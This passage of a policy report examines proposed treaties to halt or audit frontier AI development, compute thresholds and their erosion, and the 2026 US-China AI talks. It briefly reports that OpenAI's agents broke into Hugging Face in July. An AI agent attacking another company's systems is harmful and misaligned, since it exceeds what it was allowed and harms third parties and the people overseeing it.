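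Members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others to enforce the ban on states outside the treaty, but they would not have to take such measures themselves. The measures could include military attacks. Outside states would not have consented to such enforcement, so the draft appeals to the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter. Many governments and lawyers would dispute that this right covers attacking a data center before anyone has built a dangerous AI.

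### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the draft follows the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They may keep their weapons but must not help other countries get any, and they promise to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

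MIRI's ban is more equal than this. The United States and China would have special powers over the treaty, but even they would not be allowed to have a superintelligence.

The NPT is a mixed precedent. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has survived these four failures. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world would not survive a single failure of a ban, so a ban would have to work much better than the NPT has. This is the main reason the draft goes further than the NPT in authorizing action against countries outside the treaty.

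An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shared power more widely. It accompanied a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and proposed a council of 15 countries, including the same five powers. Each country had one vote and a majority could order an inspection, so the other members could have overruled the United States or China. That would make enforcement more equal but give both countries a reason not to join.

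### A milder treaty with audits

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let frontier development continue under supervision. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military developers, and the Observatory says it would need both the United States and China.

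Here, crossing the threshold triggers an audit, whereas in MIRI's draft it triggers monitoring or a ban. The legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports using thresholds to trigger audits, calling them imperfect but one of the best available ways to identify models that need further scrutiny. A misplaced threshold does less damage if it only leads to an unnecessary audit.

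Governments would find this treaty easier to accept, because they would not have to give up future models unless auditors found a serious danger. But like GovAI's plan for coordinated pauses, it works only if the tests detect the danger in time. MIRI thinks nobody can build tests that reliable yet. Someone who trusts the tests more, or expects progress to be gradual, has good reason to prefer a treaty based on audits.

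The milder treaty might also be harder to verify in some respects. Inspectors would have to check how much computation developers had used, and also whether they had tested their models properly and reported the results honestly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both kinds of claim among those a verification system might need to check.

### Better algorithms and secret projects

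More efficient algorithms could make the thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. In December 2025, MIRI suggested that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might be falling sixtyfold a year. The same drop would then take just over a year.

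MIRI proposes restricting research and lowering the thresholds if progress continues anyway. The restrictions would probably slow the exchange of ideas by preventing researchers from publishing them. But each reduction in the thresholds would bring smaller clusters under the treaty, which are the hardest to find. MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor dangerous training if it ever became possible on ordinary home computers, and do not think they should.

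Developers can also improve a model's answers without extra training by giving it more time to reason. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could stop rules that rely on training thresholds from working. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that it weakens the thresholds without making them useless. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (small pieces of text) to do as well as models trained with ten times as much computation did with 111,300. More reasoning stopped helping beyond a certain point.

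Ruiloba Portilla was more concerned that a model could spend a long time producing good answers, which developers could then use to train a better model of the same size. This method is becoming much cheaper, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year. The data could not show whether companies were already improving their models this way.

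One of the draft's assumptions has also become weaker. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft would let people keep running existing models because those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its agents did more work than its staff. A treaty signed now might need to control what existing models do, as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting would make these more intrusive controls necessary.

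A government might also join the treaty and cheat. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. As long as superintelligence requires much more computation than the treaty allows, a secret project must either be large enough to attract attention or run for years without anyone reporting it. More efficient algorithms would remove this protection, so the plan relies heavily on its research restrictions.

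Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. That calculation depends on what leaders believe. A government might accept almost any penalty if it expects to control superintelligence, but it would see no gain in building a system it thinks would kill its own people.

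### Liberty, concentrated power and war

The research ban would restrict what scientists can study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea and say they want this one as narrow as possible. They point out that American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. But it is uncertain whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

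AI research is also much less specialized than bomb design. A way to train models more cheaply might help a hospital as well as a frontier developer. The draft leaves the treaty's staff to decide exactly which research is banned, so a scientist reading it today could not always tell which projects would become illegal. Supporters can cite a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous genetic experiments. Those biologists accepted limits voluntarily, whereas this treaty would let governments punish people who refused.

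Governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. The authors reply that the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would limit the inspectors' powers and make their work more transparent. Their reply is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, because the treaty would then create new surveillance powers long before there was a comparable danger to prevent.

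The threat of military action could cause a war. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would attack a project they thought might kill everyone whether or not a treaty allowed it, and that clear rules would deter such projects and reduce misunderstandings. The draft forbids members to use an attack as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. But the attacker's evidence might be wrong, and the council might not review it until after the attack. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself.

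### Lost benefits and when the halt would end

A halt would delay whatever good more capable AI could do. Under the draft, people could keep the models they already have, and developers could get exemptions for safe, specialized systems. This would preserve some of the benefits, but researchers who rely on general-purpose models would have to wait for better ones. The authors also expect losses for the industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who doubts that a halt would reduce it much, could reasonably disagree.

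The treaty has no end date, but members would meet every three years to review it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments could prevent misuse. They also mention an internationally monitored project to continue development. None of the conditions is binding, and both the United States and China would have to agree to relax the rules, so either could prolong the halt after the other thought it was safe to resume.

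Some people who favor slowing down object that this is not a real exit plan. They would keep making AI more capable for as long as people could control it, and use the stronger models to speed up safety research. They also worry that a long halt gives countries more time to change governments, quarrel or withdraw. MIRI's researchers answer that models capable of solving the hardest safety problems may already be too dangerous to trust. The two sides mainly disagree about whether any level of AI is both powerful enough to help and safe enough to use.

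If the treaty collapsed, the chips would still exist. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Destroying the chips would delay a restart much longer, perhaps by a decade or more if governments also closed the chip factories. MIRI's researchers decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI and because they believe monitoring can work.

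### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say governments are not ready to adopt their agreement, judging in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published the draft in a conference's proceedings in July. MIRI argues in its summary that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support.

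In the meantime, the draft suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids and hospitals. They would set up direct lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Later they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits, and other countries would join.

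The first stages would give each government some experience of checking the other's claims, which it would need before it could trust a ban. They would not slow AI development. A government can do some of the preparation without an agreement, such as counting the chips on its own territory and paying engineers to test monitoring equipment.

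## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China began a few preparations of this kind in 2026, including a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Neither government agreed to slow its AI developers down.

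### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two countries had held one formal dialogue on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The planned second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office.

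Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing. On May 19, 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to launch government-to-government talks on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

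In September the governments put terms in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

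The White House published almost the same terms but called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), it said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, although the Chinese list still calls it AI. The name therefore doesn't mean the governments were negotiating about superintelligence in the campaigners' sense.

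Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if the channel had existed in July, Washington might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim was another American company. OpenAI learned of that attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and a government can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

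Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account quotes no such agreement and does not mention military decisions, though in it Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

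It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November, or what it produced if they did. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one.

| Item | Does it bind either government? | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | No, officials only exchange views | No |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to set it up, but they have published no duty to report anything | No, unless a warning leads a government to step in |
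| Human involvement in military decisions | No, there is no published text and no means of checking | No, it limits how armies use AI |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not in September, when the militaries had only agreed to conclude one | No |

### What each government wanted

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to keep competing while sharing methods for testing models and alerting each other to serious incidents. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, argues that his emphasis on non-state actors let both governments discuss a shared threat instead of their own rivalry. It also takes his talk of putting "U.S. values"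 into AI models and exporting the result as a sign that he wanted to spread American rules.

Xi told Trump in September that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. He also said they should not "guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That was probably a complaint about American restrictions on technology. Many campaigners also want human control, but a government can endorse it and keep building more capable models.

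Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials were first skeptical of Anthropic's Mythos model, seeing it as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They later came to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this fear gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to adopt new safeguards while speeding up deployment.

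### Whether China's refusal rules out an American pause

Bessent has claimed that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause." His prediction about China is plausible if the United States stops alone, since China's plans for AI agents depend on rapid progress. But neither government is known to have proposed a joint pause to the other, so nobody has tested whether China would accept one. Chinese officials could also make the same argument, citing Bessent's words as evidence that America won't pause.

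The downside of pausing depends partly on the size of the American lead. In May, Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", and Bessent called China "substantially behind us". If they were right, American developers could stop for a while and still be ahead when they resumed.

The Fudan scholars think the lead is smaller. They cite Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Demis Hassabis had said in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind. But the gap may be larger on difficult tasks than on Arena, and both estimates came before Mythos. Private investment in AI was also about 23 times as high in the United States as in China.

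On either estimate, Bessent's argument works much better against an indefinite American halt than against a short delay or a verified joint pause.

China's pace also depends partly on American decisions about chips. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. If every company bought its full allowance, the total would be about 750,000 chips, which is within MIRI's estimated range for the number of H100s already smuggled into China. An official whose top priority was staying ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse those sales.

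Beijing was reluctant to accept the chips. The United States required a share of the revenue and wanted the chips to pass through American territory for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. China's own suppliers also made more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in its market in 2025. In November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

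The United States can therefore slow Chinese developers somewhat without China's consent. But Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further controls to push China toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, American influence over China's chip supply will shrink, and a later agreement will depend more on China's willingness to join.

### Technical exchange or negotiated limits

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for regular meetings at which technical experts compare ways of testing and controlling models. The experts would start with a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Without trading concessions, each government would take precautions because it thought them worthwhile, as Biden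 and Xi did when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides had built some trust.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are too ambitious for the next phase of the talks.

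Their own approach can't solve the collective action problem directly. If each government will hold back only when the other does, a dialogue that excludes such bargains leaves both racing. The dialogue could still slow them if it convinced both that the danger was serious enough for pausing to be in their own interest, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Each government may discount the other's warnings as propaganda, but its own scientists could confirm a test result. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

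Export controls complicate both approaches. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of the technical meetings, and so does McGuire, who favors tighter controls. Singer rejects any deal in which the United States eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. One reason for caution is that China could drop its commitments at any time, and the United States could not easily recover the chips it had sold. But access to technology is one of China's main requests, so American negotiators who refuse to discuss it would have to offer something else in return for real limits, probably restraint by American developers.

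Distrust is another obstacle. In a memo before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The memo concerned the distillation of American models. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Even a modest exchange must take this suspicion into account, and Singer warns that experts should not explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data.

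Chinese companies let anyone download almost all their models, which would be a further problem for negotiated limits. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China to change this, since Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, so an agreement that ignored downloadable models would leave a large gap.

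### What the United Nations can require

China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a series of meetings where governments discuss how to govern it. The panel can assess evidence, and the meetings give smaller countries a hearing, but neither can order a government or company to stop training a model. The General Assembly can only recommend that countries limit AI development. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. Governments could also negotiate a treaty through the UN, but it would bind only the states that joined. The Trump administration opposes moving toward global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance",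 Stan reported.

### What put AI on the agenda

Alarm about hacking seems to have done more to restart the talks than any protest or petition. On April 7, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point, and Lee thinks it was at least part of the reason for the momentum before the Beijing summit. Bessent also mentioned Mythos in the interview where he described the planned talks. Anthropic's disclosure therefore probably contributed more than its later appeals for a slower pace.

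Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, before the lab employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so none of these can explain the agreement. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race had already held marches in London and San Francisco, but there is no sign that either government was responding to them.

Public pressure may have had more influence on the September terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. Bessent had made the incident channel a priority in talks the weekend before, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a warning system is an obvious response to such an attack. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China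 AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the campaigns influenced him at all, they helped win better communication, which requires almost nothing of developers.

American campaigns also put pressure on only one of the two governments, because Xi does not face a competitive election. Test results from Chinese laboratories are more likely to persuade Chinese leaders than a march in San Francisco.
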